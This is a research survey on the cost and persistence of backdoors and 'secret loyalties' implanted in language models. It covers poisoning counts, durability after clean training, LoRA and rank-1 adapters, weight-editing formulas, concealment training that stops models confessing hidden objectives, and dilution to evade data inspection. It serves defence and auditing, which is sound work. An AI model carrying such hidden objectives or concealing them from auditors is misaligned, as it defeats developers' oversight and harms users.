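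The team implanted the backdoor in three Qwen coding models using 2,345 pairs of examples, each with a poisoned example and a clean counterpart. This took 1,000 updates to all of the weights, with eight examples per update. For the developer's part, the team ran 3,000 clean fine-tuning updates of the same size, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The attacker's and developer's data had no programming tasks in common. The first three columns of results are for the plain backdoor, and the last two are for a version that the attacker trained further before release to make the backdoor last.

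| Parameters | Activation at release | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Durable version after fine-tuning | Durable version after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the plain backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' models, although it had strengthened the backdoor that Hu and colleagues implanted in pretraining. Unlike Hu and colleagues' models, Zhan and colleagues' had already learned the test's conversation format, so fine-tuning could only weaken the link between the trigger and the response. Model size didn't predict whether the backdoor survived here either.

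Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing, probably because it changed the weights much less than the fine-tuning did, since it used a learning rate 100 times lower and a twentieth as many steps. The paper reports that activation in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning when the trigger came early in a task, but with only 100 test prompts, this change could easily be chance.

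Removing most of what remained of the backdoor took much more training than installing it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, another 3,100 updates on the same clean data lowered activation only from 20% to 17%, and about 3,100 more on new data lowered it to 2%. The developer would have made about nine times as many updates as the attacker, without eliminating the payload or knowing it was there. The new data consisted of failed attempts at programming tasks, so it is unclear whether the larger drop came from the data being new, or whether the model could still program well afterwards.

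These percentages apply to one set of data. An earlier version of the experiment used similar settings but split the data differently, with some overlap. In that version, 49% of the backdoor's activation survived fine-tuning in the smallest model, compared with 8% in the table.

### Training past 100% activation

Two backdoors can both activate on every triggered prompt and still differ greatly in how long they last. Activation reaches its ceiling once the payload is the model's most likely output, but further training can still make it more likely. Zhan and colleagues therefore measure a backdoor's strength by its loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives the payload when the trigger is present. One clean update changes this loss as follows:

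new loss ≈ old loss − η(g_b · g_c)

Here η is the learning rate, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and g_c is the gradient of the loss on clean data. The clean update weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, which makes their product negative, and has almost no effect on it if they are unrelated. The formula holds for a single small update and can't predict a whole training run, but it explains why a backdoor with a low initial loss should take longer to remove. When the team compared variants of one model with similar gradient alignment, the weakest backdoors kept 23% activation after clean fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%.

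The Llama replication supports this. It applied safety fine-tuning to copies of the 70-billion-parameter models saved at several stages of implanting, from 100 steps to the end, and more implanting generally gave a more persistent backdoor. A count of the poisoned examples needed for 80% or 90% activation, such as the roughly 1,000 in Pallakonda and colleagues' date-triggered agent, therefore shows only what is needed for a backdoor to work on the day of release. One that survives later training takes more implanting, but these studies don't show how much more.

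Making a backdoor survive later training may take little extra compute. For the 7-billion-parameter coding agent, it took 500 additional LoRA updates on two examples each, or about 1,000 examples processed, compared with 8,000 for the original implant. This count excludes the trial runs that the team used to choose its settings.

More poisoned data alone doesn't guarantee a more persistent backdoor. In the two smaller Llama models, the backdoor trained on 50,000 poisoned examples outlasted the one trained on 222,000. The models also differed in whether their data was distilled, so the comparison doesn't mean that less data is better.

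Implanting a backdoor may also make a model worse at ordinary tasks, which could give the backdoor away. Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 programming tasks before the implant and only 20 afterwards. Some of that loss may come from the clean half of the training data; the team didn't check by fine-tuning a comparison model on that half alone. Hughes, Xing and colleagues used cheap fine-tuning to backdoor a few hundred models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and found that the models also became easier to jailbreak with unrelated phrases. They doubt that any developer would put models with such side effects into production. They didn't test whether the backdoors survived later training, but heavier training to make a backdoor last could plausibly make these effects worse.

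These implanters all controlled the whole fine-tuning run, so the results show what an insider or a publisher could do. A contractor who slips examples into someone else's dataset, or an outsider who poisons web pages, can't add a second stage of training to strengthen a backdoor that clean data is weakening.

None of these teams reduced the poison count step by step until the backdoor no longer survived, so 50,000 poisoned examples is only the smallest amount that worked in the Llama replication. Implanting the most persistent of the Llama backdoors took little more than one H100-hour. A hundred such runs, with different poison counts and random seeds, would be enough to measure a minimum for one model and one harmless payload, and would cost about $360 before the removal training.

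## What a narrow loyalty costs compared with a fixed trigger

Most of the backdoors in the earlier experiments link a fixed trigger to one kind of output. A narrow loyalty requires more of the model, which must recognise a kind of situation, tell the principal from similar people and fit its answer to the conversation. Lamerton and Roger trained both kinds of implant into the same model. The fixed-trigger backdoor worked on every test after fewer than 900 training examples. The narrow loyalty was trained on 60,237 conversations and activated about 70% of the time.

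They attribute this gap to the complexity of the behaviour. Complexity probably explains part of it, but the evidence for the gap is much weaker than the two numbers suggest, because they never tried a smaller dataset for the loyalty and judged the two implants by different standards.

### One politician and 60,237 conversations

The principal in this experiment is a real politician whom the paper does not name. The loyalty should activate when a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would benefit this politician. Instead of refusing, the model should then encourage the user to take harmful action. In every other conversation, it should behave like an ordinary assistant.

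Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using LoRA at rank 16. Other language models wrote the training conversations. About 39,000 of these (65%) were poisoned examples. The other 21,000 or so were near misses in which the model refuses, either because the activation condition is absent or because the user wants to help a different politician. Each run went through the data about 1.35 times in batches of eight, for a total of roughly 81,000 conversations and 10,000 weight updates.

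The training also penalised the model for drifting away from its original behaviour on ordinary conversations, which came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. The penalty uses a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each token it is

KL = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) ÷ Q(v))

where P(v) is the probability that the original model gives to a possible next token v, Q(v) is the probability that the trained model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with an average of 0.0043, which means that the original model's typical choices became only about 0.4% less probable. An auditor who compared the two models on everyday questions would see almost no difference.

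For the main test, a different language model wrote new conversations with new kinds of users and writing styles. A judge model read each reply, and a conversation counted as an activation if any reply in it showed the payload. The table gives the results for all seven models. Selectivity is the share of near-miss conversations in which the payload did not appear, so a selectivity of 98% means a false activation rate of 2%.

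| Parameters | Training data | Activation | Selectivity for the condition | Selectivity for the principal | Activation in informed audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Full set | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 40% |
| 7 billion | Full set | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 50% |
| 32 billion | Full set | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 40% |
| 7 billion | Poisoned examples only | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% | 70% |
| 7 billion | Diluted to 12.5% poison | 61.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
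| 7 billion | Diluted to 6.25% poison | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 15% |
| 7 billion | Diluted to 3.125% poison | 55.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The activation rates are probably somewhat too high. The team checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and disagreed with five, all of which were false positives. Among the checked conversations with the right condition and the right politician, 12 of the 14 reported activations were real. If that proportion holds generally, the true rate is closer to 60% than 70%.

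The paper also doesn't report how often the original models would have encouraged the same users. This matters most for the smallest model, because small models often comply with harmful requests anyway. In the informed audits, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the trained one.

### Weak activation outside the test set

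The last column of the table comes from a less scripted test using Petri, an auditing program in which one language model invents scenarios and converses with the model under examination. In the informed audits, the team gave Petri the principal's identity, the conditions that activated the loyalty and a description of the payload, so it could play a user who should activate the loyalty. The models trained on the full set still activated in only 40% to 50% of these conversations. Each figure comes from 20 conversations, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%.

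When Petri ran without the principal's identity, people who read the transcripts never saw the loyalty activate. That helps an implanter avoid detection, but it also suggests that the loyalty might often fail to activate for real users. Lamerton and Roger conclude that their fine-tuning produced an especially narrow behaviour, and they expect an attacker with better data could overcome this. If they are right, the quality and variety of the training conversations limited the loyalty more than their number did, and 60,237 is a poor estimate of how many conversations a dependable loyalty would need.

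### What the near misses teach

To find out what the 21,000 near misses contributed, the team trained another 7-billion-parameter model on the poisoned examples alone. Its activation rate was 77.0%, compared with 69.5% for the model trained on the full set, a difference that chance could explain. But it was much less selective, producing the payload in 22% of conversations where the condition was absent and in 19% of conversations about other politicians.

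The model wrongly activated in 39 of 100 conversations where the user's extreme views were directed against the principal, but in only 5 of 100 where the user had no extreme views. It had apparently learned to respond to extreme talk about the principal, whether or not the action would help. Its mistakes about other politicians mainly involved those who resembled the principal politically. It activated in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about another. These samples are small, and the judge was least accurate on this group, so Lamerton and Roger think the true rate for other politicians is closer to 13% than 19%.

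The model therefore learned the limits of its loyalty from the near misses. Without them, it became loyal to a type of politician, which an auditor has more chances to notice.

Clarke and colleagues' results suggested that near misses might also strengthen a loyalty, since clean lists of numbers strengthened their German backdoor. This comparison shows no sign of that effect, but it is an imperfect test. Both runs penalized the model for drifting from the original, so even the model trained only on poisoned examples was learning to stay normal in ordinary conversation.

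The experiment doesn't show how many near misses the model needs, because the team included either all of them or none. Pallakonda and colleagues' coding agent needed roughly 2,000 clean examples before it reliably behaved normally without the trigger, but it only had to recognise one kind of trigger. Nobody has measured this for a condition that depends on a user's intentions.

### Dilution with the same number of poisoned examples

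Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures in which poisoned examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. They lowered the share by adding ordinary WildChat conversations, and kept the number of poisoned examples used in training, counting repeats, at about 48,000 in every run. The undiluted run used only slightly more, about 53,000.

On the scripted conversations, adding clean data mostly didn't weaken the effect of a fixed amount of poison. Activation was 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5%, with no clear trend, although the last figure is further below the undiluted model's than chance would easily explain. No run used a much smaller dose of poison, so these results don't establish the minimum needed.

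Dilution had a much larger effect in the informed audits. The three diluted models activated in 3 of 60 conversations, compared with 10 of 20 for the undiluted one. Ordinary conversations may have confined the loyalty to situations that closely resembled the training data. That would fit Clarke and colleagues' finding that clean examples help a backdoor spread to new tasks only when they resemble the poisoned examples. WildChat's everyday requests mostly don't resemble the poisoned examples.

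Dilution also makes training more expensive. At a poison share of 3.125%, 48,000 poisoned exposures require a run of about 1.5 million conversations, 19 times as many as the undiluted run processed. An implanter who only edits someone else's dataset doesn't pay for the extra training, but has to hide the poison from whoever inspects the data.

To test such an inspection, the team had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were. At 12.5% poison, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. One poisoned conversation should be enough to start an investigation, since there is no innocent reason to train an assistant on it. But in the 3.125% mixture, two of the roughly 97 clean conversations also got the highest rating. At that rate,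 a developer with a million conversations would have about 20,000 false alarms.

### How much of the gap is complexity

The fixed-trigger backdoor was about the same politician. A fixed sentence triggered a short declaration of affection. Lamerton and Roger trained the backdoor into the 7-billion-parameter model with the same LoRA settings and tested it at intervals during training. It went from failing to working between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% activation by 896, which is within the range of thresholds from other fine-tuning experiments.

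In the baseline, these LoRA settings implanted a simple behaviour in about 110 weight updates, so slow training in general can't explain why the loyalty had 10,000. Lamerton and Roger report when during training the backdoor began to work, but only the final result for the loyalty. Their data therefore don't support their claim that the loyalty "requires" the full training file to reach 70% to 77% activation. It might have reached 70% after 5,000 conversations and stayed there.

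Activation may have levelled off before training ended. Models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters finished with activation rates within half a percentage point of the 7-billion-parameter model's. If the rates had still been rising, models of such different sizes would probably have finished further apart. The limit was perhaps set by the test conversations or the quality of the data. Testing copies of the models saved partway through training would settle the question without a new run.

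The two implants also had to meet different standards. The backdoor reached 100% activation early, but its false activation rate peaked at 21% around 1,024 examples and fell to 1% only by 16,000. The loyalty's false activation rate was at most 2.5%, measured on near misses chosen to be confusing. A fixed-trigger backdoor held to the same limit would therefore need between 1,024 and 16,000 examples. The loyalty run processed 81,000 conversations, roughly 5 to 80 times as many, and the gap would be smaller if the loyalty was ready before the end of the run.

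The two kinds of example also differ. The backdoor's payload is a single short sentence, whereas the loyalty appears over a long exchange, with about ten judged replies in each test conversation. If the training conversations were similarly long, each loyalty example contained far more text, and the gap in tokens could be wider than the gap in examples.

Both the trigger and the payload added complexity here, but other experiments suggest that neither has to require much poisoned data on its own. Souly and colleagues used about 30 poisoned examples to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with many different harmful requests after a fixed trigger. So a payload that varies with the request and overrides safety training doesn't necessarily take thousands of examples. In Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, a naturally occurring trigger worked far better than a rare string.

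Training a model to tell similar cases apart does seem to take a lot of compute or data, as the eightfold increase for Bowers and colleagues' safety classifier suggests. Similarly, in Lamerton and Roger's fixed-trigger run, the model learned to respond to the trigger long before it learned to respond only to the trigger. Most of the extra compute or data for a narrow loyalty may therefore go into making it activate only for one person and one kind of intention, with less going into the behaviour itself.

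Testing this would take four implants in the same model. A fixed phrase would trigger two of them, and a kind of situation would trigger the other two. In each pair, one implant would produce a fixed sentence and the other an answer fitted to the conversation. Lamerton and Roger built the simplest and the most complex of the four. If researchers built the other two and held all four to the same limit on false activation, they could tell how much of the compute and data is needed for the trigger and how much for the payload.

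### A loyalty from 3,000 demonstrations

A second published loyalty took much less data to train. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for testing auditing methods, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of these is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The team also trained versions of the smaller Qwen 3 14B on the same datasets.

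They implanted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, the model trained on 3,000 conversations in which another language model acted out the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Some of the first 3,000 were borderline cases in which the behaviour should not appear, so the number of true demonstrations is lower. In the second, the model trained on 40,000 synthetic documents instead of demonstrations. These documents were about a fictional AI system and described evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour. At test time, the team told the model in its instructions that it was this system.

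| | Lamerton and Roger | *AuditBench*, demonstrations | *AuditBench*, documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples that teach the loyalty | About 39,000 | At most 3,000 | 40,000 |
| Other training examples | About 21,000 near misses | 3,000 ordinary conversations | None reported |
| Passes through the data | About 1.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight updates | About 10,000 | 750 | 5,000 |
| LoRA rank | 16 | 64 | 64 |
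| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 70 billion | 70 billion |

Training on 3,000 conversations was enough to make the *AuditBench* loyalty measurable, with about a thirteenth of the poisoned examples and weight updates in Lamerton and Roger's run. By their reasoning, this loyalty should also have needed a large dataset, because its trigger is semantic (a topic of conversation) and the model has to adapt the payload to each question.

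The comparison doesn't prove that their loyalty would have worked with 3,000. A slant in foreign policy is a milder payload than encouragement of violence, and Llama has had no comparable training to refuse it. The Llama model is also larger. Above all, the *AuditBench* test was easier. *AuditBench* generated its 50 test scenarios with much the same pipeline as the training data, and included only situations where the behaviour should appear. All the trained Llama models showed their behaviours more strongly than the original did, but the test doesn't measure false activation or show whether the model with the foreign-policy slant would favour another country in the same way.

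Like the 60,237, the 3,000 is an amount that one team chose. It was enough to produce a loyalty with a flexible payload, so it is an upper limit on the amount needed. The true minimum for this model could be a few hundred.

Many of Sheshadri and colleagues' models confessed to their hidden behaviour when asked directly, so the team added a training stage that Lamerton and Roger didn't have. They had another model try to extract confessions, rewrote the revealing answers, and trained on the rewritten answers along with 1,000 of the original demonstrations so that the behaviour wouldn't fade. Training worked better when it also penalised the original confessions. The paper gives no total for this stage, but the auditing-agents collection on Hugging Face lists sets of 452 to 708 such conversations for three of the other behaviours. If the loyalty's set was similar in size, hiding the loyalty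 took less data than instilling it.

Implanting the loyalty used either 40,000 documents or 3,000 demonstration conversations, and the method with more data also left hidden behaviours easier to find. After the simpler form of concealment training, an auditing agent with ordinary chat access identified the hidden behaviour in 40% of its attempts on the document-trained models and about 34% on the demonstration-trained ones. With a tool that had the model continue unformatted text, the rate for the document-trained models rose to 87%. These rates are averages over all the behaviours, so the figures for the loyalty alone could differ.

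### A hidden objective in three stages

The implants described so far respond to a particular phrase, topic or kind of user. For a model with a more general aim, the best-documented training data come from a 2025 auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, in which teams tried to discover the hidden objective of a specially trained model. The model was trained to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during an assistant's training, by exploiting their supposed errors. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

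Marks and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and released it with its training data. They followed the same three stages but simplified the second by using direct preference optimisation instead of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

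| Stage | Training data | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Synthetic documents describing 52 reward-model biases | Not stated in the replication's report | Teach the model what the biases are |
| Post-training | Pairs of answers, one exploiting more biases than the other | About 63,300 | Make the model act on them |
| Adversarial training | Pairs of answers, one concealing the objective and one confessing it | 3,573 | Teach the model to hide it |

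The second-stage figure comes from the auditing-agents collection, and the third-stage figure comes from *When Are Concealment Features Learned*, a later analysis of the released model. The first stage of the replication reused the original experiment's documents. All three stages used LoRA at rank 256, with a new adapter for each.

Concealment was again the smaller part of the work. Before the last stage, an automated interrogator could get the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards the model almost never confessed, even when the interrogator knew the secret.

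The second stage provides better evidence on complexity than a simple count. The team kept five biases out of its training data to see whether the model would exploit them anyway, as it should if it had learned the general objective. The model exploited them more often after preference training than after mid-training. The team then tried ordinary fine-tuning on the better answers alone, also about 63,300 rows, and the resulting model exploited the five biases less often than before the second stage.

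Two datasets of the same size, built from the same answers, therefore moved the model in opposite directions. The team tentatively suggests that its filter missed some examples where one of the five biases could have applied but didn't appear. Fine-tuning on those answers would teach the model to leave the bias out. In preference training, both the better and worse answers would leave it out, so comparing them would teach only the general habit of exploiting whichever biases apply. Whatever the cause, the number of examples didn't determine how far the behaviour spread. An estimate of the resources needed to train in a broad behaviour has to specify the training method as well as the amount of data.

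The objective also generalised less well in Llama than in the original Haiku model. Llama exploited a new bias described in the prompt only slightly more often when the bias was attributed to a reward model than when it was attributed to another source, such as an academic reviewer. In Haiku, that difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

This model does not have a loyalty. No person or organisation benefits from chocolate in a salad dressing, and the model doesn't have to judge when it is safe to act. It was trained on more than 66,000 pairs of answers in addition to the documents, which gives only a rough idea of how much data an implant that activates in many contexts might need. Neither team looked for the smallest amount that would work.

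### Released loyalties without a published cost

A 2026 hackathon on secret loyalties, organised by the research group Apart Research, produced several other loyal models, but their pages don't include the amount of training data used. *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, by xero91, offers ten LoRA adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, each loyal to a different undisclosed principal, such as a nation state, a corporation or an ideology. All ten have the same kind of slanted framing as their payload, so differences between them should reflect the principal and the topic.

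Those differences are large. Activation and selectivity for the condition both ranged from 50% to 100%, and none of the ten adapters activated for the wrong principal. The activation rates are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that each adapter was tested on only 12 prompts, so much of the spread could be chance. If we knew how many training examples each adapter used, this collection could begin to show whether loyalty to some principals takes more data than loyalty to others.

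*Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, by ShayanShamsi, comes closest to the two-by-two experiment that would separate the effect of the trigger from that of the payload. Its models have 3 or 7 billion parameters and covertly favour a soft-drink brand or treat *Shrek* as the best film ever made. They vary in whether they activate on any relevant topic or only when a trigger appears, and in whether they give a canned line or fit their answer to the conversation. The page gives no dataset sizes or training times.

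In *sl-organism-a-7b*, Alamerton deliberately withholds the details because participants in a detection challenge are supposed to work out whether the model has a loyalty at all. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since a full account of how to build a loyal model would also help attackers. But the numbers of examples and training steps alone reveal little, and defenders need them to decide how small a set of suspicious data is worth investigating.

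No published experiment reports how much compute and data it takes to implant a broad loyalty. Forethought lists as an open question whether current methods can build one at all. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a description of the research programme they lead, also includes the question of how broad a loyal model's activation and actions can be.

The disagreement over whether broader implants need more data is unresolved for lack of measurements. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a loyalty that generalises probably needs substantially more poisoned data than a simple backdoor. If so, filtering is a more promising defence, because the attacker has to get more documents past it. The essay describes the amount as uncertain and calls for experiments.

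In the discussion below the essay, its author accepts that an attacker might exploit what a model already knows about the world, first using documents to establish a fictional character with a secret loyalty and then fine-tuning the model to adopt that character. This could reduce the data needed. The document-trained *AuditBench* models are a partial test, since they learned about a fictional system's loyalty and acted on it when told they were that system. However, training them took 40,000 documents, and they favoured a country only in policy discussions, where an auditor who thought to ask about Russia could find the slant.

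## GPU time and prices for adapters and weight edits

A publisher who releases an altered open model pays for the GPU time needed to alter it. Researchers report that implanting a hidden behaviour in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters took between 16 seconds and five hours on hardware that anyone can rent. The cheapest methods leave most of the model's weights unchanged. They either train a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the fixed original ones, or edit a few of the original matrices directly.

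### LoRA runs of minutes to hours

Pallakonda and colleagues trained their backdoored coding agent with rank-64 adapters. On the full set of 6,362 examples, training on four A100s took about 25 minutes (1.7 GPU-hours) for the 4-billion-parameter model and about 30 minutes (2 GPU-hours) for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The team also tried adding a stage of reinforcement learning, which was the most expensive part of the implant. It ran on five A100s for 97 to 181 minutes, or 8 to 15 GPU-hours, and changed the activation rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. Its only measurable effect was to make false activations somewhat rarer when the model's output was sampled more randomly.

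*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) gives times for a larger model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The paper adapted a training method that had used 16 H100s. With rank-256 LoRA, eight A100s were enough, and ten passes through the data took about five hours, or 40 GPU-hours. Training was the quickest step. Producing the 210 poisoned examples took about eight hours, and a full test on 680 examples took up to 17 hours.

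*Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports how much time testing adds on an H200, a newer Nvidia processor. In a reduced setting with a Llama model, fine-tuning and a quick check of the loss took about 3 minutes. Generating answers to measure the activation rate raised the total to 10 minutes. In the full setting, it raised the total from 40 minutes to about 3 hours.

Searching for a better implant takes many times more GPU time than training one. In the same paper, a search for more effective poisoned examples used 1,500 short runs and took about 76 GPU-hours. The reported experiments took 5,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours in total, and preliminary work roughly doubled that. An attacker who can copy settings that already work needs only a few runs.

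### Backdoored adapters in public repositories

Users can download an adapter and add it to a model they already have, so a publisher doesn't have to release a whole model. Lelle (2026) reports in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of adapters. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that adapters reach users without any institutional review.

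Lelle poisoned an adapter that turns a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs with instructions intended to take over an AI system. The backdoor was designed to make the filter label an injection harmless if it began with the trigger. Adding 10 poisoned examples to the 546 clean training examples didn't create the backdoor, but adding 25 made it work on every triggered input. Between those counts, the average activation rate over three random seeds rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 94% with 24. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed near 95% throughout, so the usual accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

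This threshold is close to the 32 examples that Bowers and colleagues needed for another safety classifier, but it depends on the trigger and the model. A longer trigger made of common words reached only 79% on average with 25 poisoned examples. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed fewer examples than the small one, reaching 58% with five and nearly its maximum with 15. Both models had the same task and trigger, so this is more direct evidence than most that larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples.

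Each run used little compute, with 200 updates of 16 examples, each at most 2,048 tokens long. At 4 FLOP per parameter per token, this comes to at most 4 × 10^16 FLOP, or less than two minutes on an H100 at 40% utilisation. The H100 time is calculated, and Lelle used a DGX Spark, a desktop machine with a slower processor.

Lelle's results are mixed on whether an adapter's small size makes it easier to inspect. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a simple statistic of the adapter's weights separated all 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones without running the model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the same statistic did only slightly better than chance. Testing with possible trigger phrases worked at both sizes, but on the smaller model it missed four or five of the 30 poisoned adapters when none of the phrases resembled the trigger. The missed adapters all had weak backdoors.

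An attacker can also start from someone else's adapter. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) considers an attacker who alters and reshares an adapter using only its published files and task description. The survey reports that this worked on six public adapters, with a high activation rate and few false activations. The attacker doesn't need the original training data, which may have taken far more effort to collect than the backdoor takes to add.

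### Adapters of rank 1 and steering vectors

Lelle also varied the rank. With 25 poisoned examples, rank-16 and rank-32 adapters reached 100% activation, but rank-8 adapters reached only 53%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was about the same at all three ranks.

The weaker result is more likely due to slower learning at a lower rank than to too few trained parameters. Every run stopped after 200 updates, and a rank-8 adapter on all the main matrices of this model has about 9.2 million trained parameters, which seems ample for a rule that changes one label. Longer runs at rank 8 would test whether slower learning is the cause. If it is, an implanter can make up for a lower rank with more training instead of more poisoned examples.

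Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor, which worked even at rank 1, supports this view. The mathematics also shows how such a small update can hold a trigger. At rank 1, the two thin matrices shrink to two lists of numbers, a and b. For an input x, the altered layer computes

output = Wx + γb(a · x)

The product a · x is a single number measuring how strongly the input x matches the pattern in the list a. If training fits a to the trigger, the product is large when the trigger is present and close to zero otherwise. When it is large, the list b pushes the model towards the payload. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the two lists hold 8,192 numbers in total.

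A single rank-1 adapter can also be enough to make a model misbehave far outside the narrow subject of its training data, according to 2025 work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

A steering vector is smaller still. It is a list of numbers, 4,096 for the layer above, that software adds to a model's internal activity while the model runs. The same paper finds that steering can also cause broad misalignment. But a steering vector has no counterpart to a · x, so it adds the same numbers for every prompt. This makes it poorly suited to a backdoor unless other software switches it on when the trigger appears.

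Lowering an adapter's rank saves storage but hardly any time. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* gives the compute per layer as proportional to 2Nd² + 3Ndr, where N is the batch size, d the layer width and r the rank. At a width of 4,096, the rank-dependent term adds 0.6% at rank 16 and 9% at rank 256. Cutting the rank from 16 to 1 would therefore save less than 1% of the compute.

### Editing weights without a training run

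Weight editing comes from research on correcting single facts in a model, such as the name of a company's chief executive. It treats a matrix W as a lookup table. An input k, called the key, produces an output v = Wk, called the value. To implant a backdoor, an editor wants a change Δ that gives new values V₁ for the keys K₁ that appear with the trigger, but leaves the values for ordinary keys K₀ as they were. This is a least-squares problem, which means finding the Δ that minimises a sum of squared errors:

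‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖²

The first term grows when ordinary outputs change, and the second grows when triggered outputs miss their target. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

With a single key, this Δ has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA update. Editing methods still use a short gradient-based search to find the values V₁, but it adjusts only a few vectors. The weights then change in one calculation.

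*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to treat implanting a backdoor in a language model as an editing problem. Its payloads were simple, such as labelling any film review negative. Editing with 15 poisoned examples on one A100 took 120 seconds for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 380 seconds for a 6-billion-parameter one. Full fine-tuning on a poisoned set of 67,349 reviews took 7,780 and 16,190 seconds, respectively. Both methods reached activation rates of 99% to 100% on reviews.

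Editing was 43 to 65 times faster in this comparison, mostly because it used a smaller dataset. Fully fine-tuning the smaller model on the same 15 examples took only 200 seconds. On those examples, editing reached 100% activation, compared with 74% for fine-tuning, and barely changed the model's score on unrelated questions, which fine-tuning lowered by a quarter. Editing also needed about 10 gigabytes of memory, compared with 60 for full fine-tuning on the large set, so it would fit on an ordinary desktop graphics card.

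The 120 seconds don't include the time to calculate K₀K₀ᵀ, a summary of the model's ordinary keys that the formula needs. Li and colleagues reused one that other researchers had calculated from 100,000 text samples. Someone editing a newly released model would have to calculate it first, but only once per model.

A later method was faster and had a harder payload. In *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025) edited a 7-billion-parameter model in 15.64 seconds so that it would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. This time is reported in the main text for an RTX 8000, an older workstation card, but according to the appendix the team calculated its edits on an A800, a data-centre processor, so it is unclear which hardware was timed.

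In that study, triggered compliance ranged from 63% in Llama-2-7B to 87% in Vicuna-7B. Before the edit, Llama-2-7B complied with 10% of the harmful requests and Vicuna-7B with 40%, so the edit added about 50 percentage points in each. The triggered rates are lower than the best results from fine-tuned backdoors, such as the 96% Souly and colleagues measured for a similar payload with 100 poisoned examples.

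### Whether edited backdoors generalise and last

An edit ties the trigger to particular outputs, which can limit how well the behaviour generalises. When Li and colleagues rephrased the prompt around the film reviews, activation fell by only about 7 percentage points. When they changed the name of the target label to a near-synonym, activation fell from 100% to 61% in the smaller model and 58% in the larger one. The models had partly learned to produce a particular word rather than a negative judgement. A narrow loyalty needs answers fitted to each conversation, so it would be much harder to implant with this kind of edit than a fixed label.

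Li and colleagues also found signs that larger models need more examples. With 5 to 11 examples, activation was considerably higher in a 1.5-billion-parameter model than in a 13-billion-parameter one, though both did well with 15. Lelle found the opposite for adapters, so the effect of model size may depend on the method.

The original tests suggested that edits last. After fine-tuning on the full clean training sets for two classification tasks, activation stayed between 85% and 100%. Cui and colleagues repeated the method on newer models and got backdoors that were much weaker but still persisted.

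| Model | Activation at release | After fine-tuning on clean reviews | After further training on mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49% | 53% | 55% |

The edit outlasted the team's ordinary fine-tuned backdoor in the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its payload appeared only about half the time. The edit also cut the smallest model's accuracy on clean reviews to 70%, about 20 percentage points below the fine-tuned versions, and a user would probably notice the drop.

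It isn't clear why the later results are so much weaker. The choice of layers may be part of the reason, since the method Li and colleagues used is sensitive to which layers it edits, and settings that suit one model may not suit another. Age alone can't be the reason, because they reported at least 97% activation on reviews for Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

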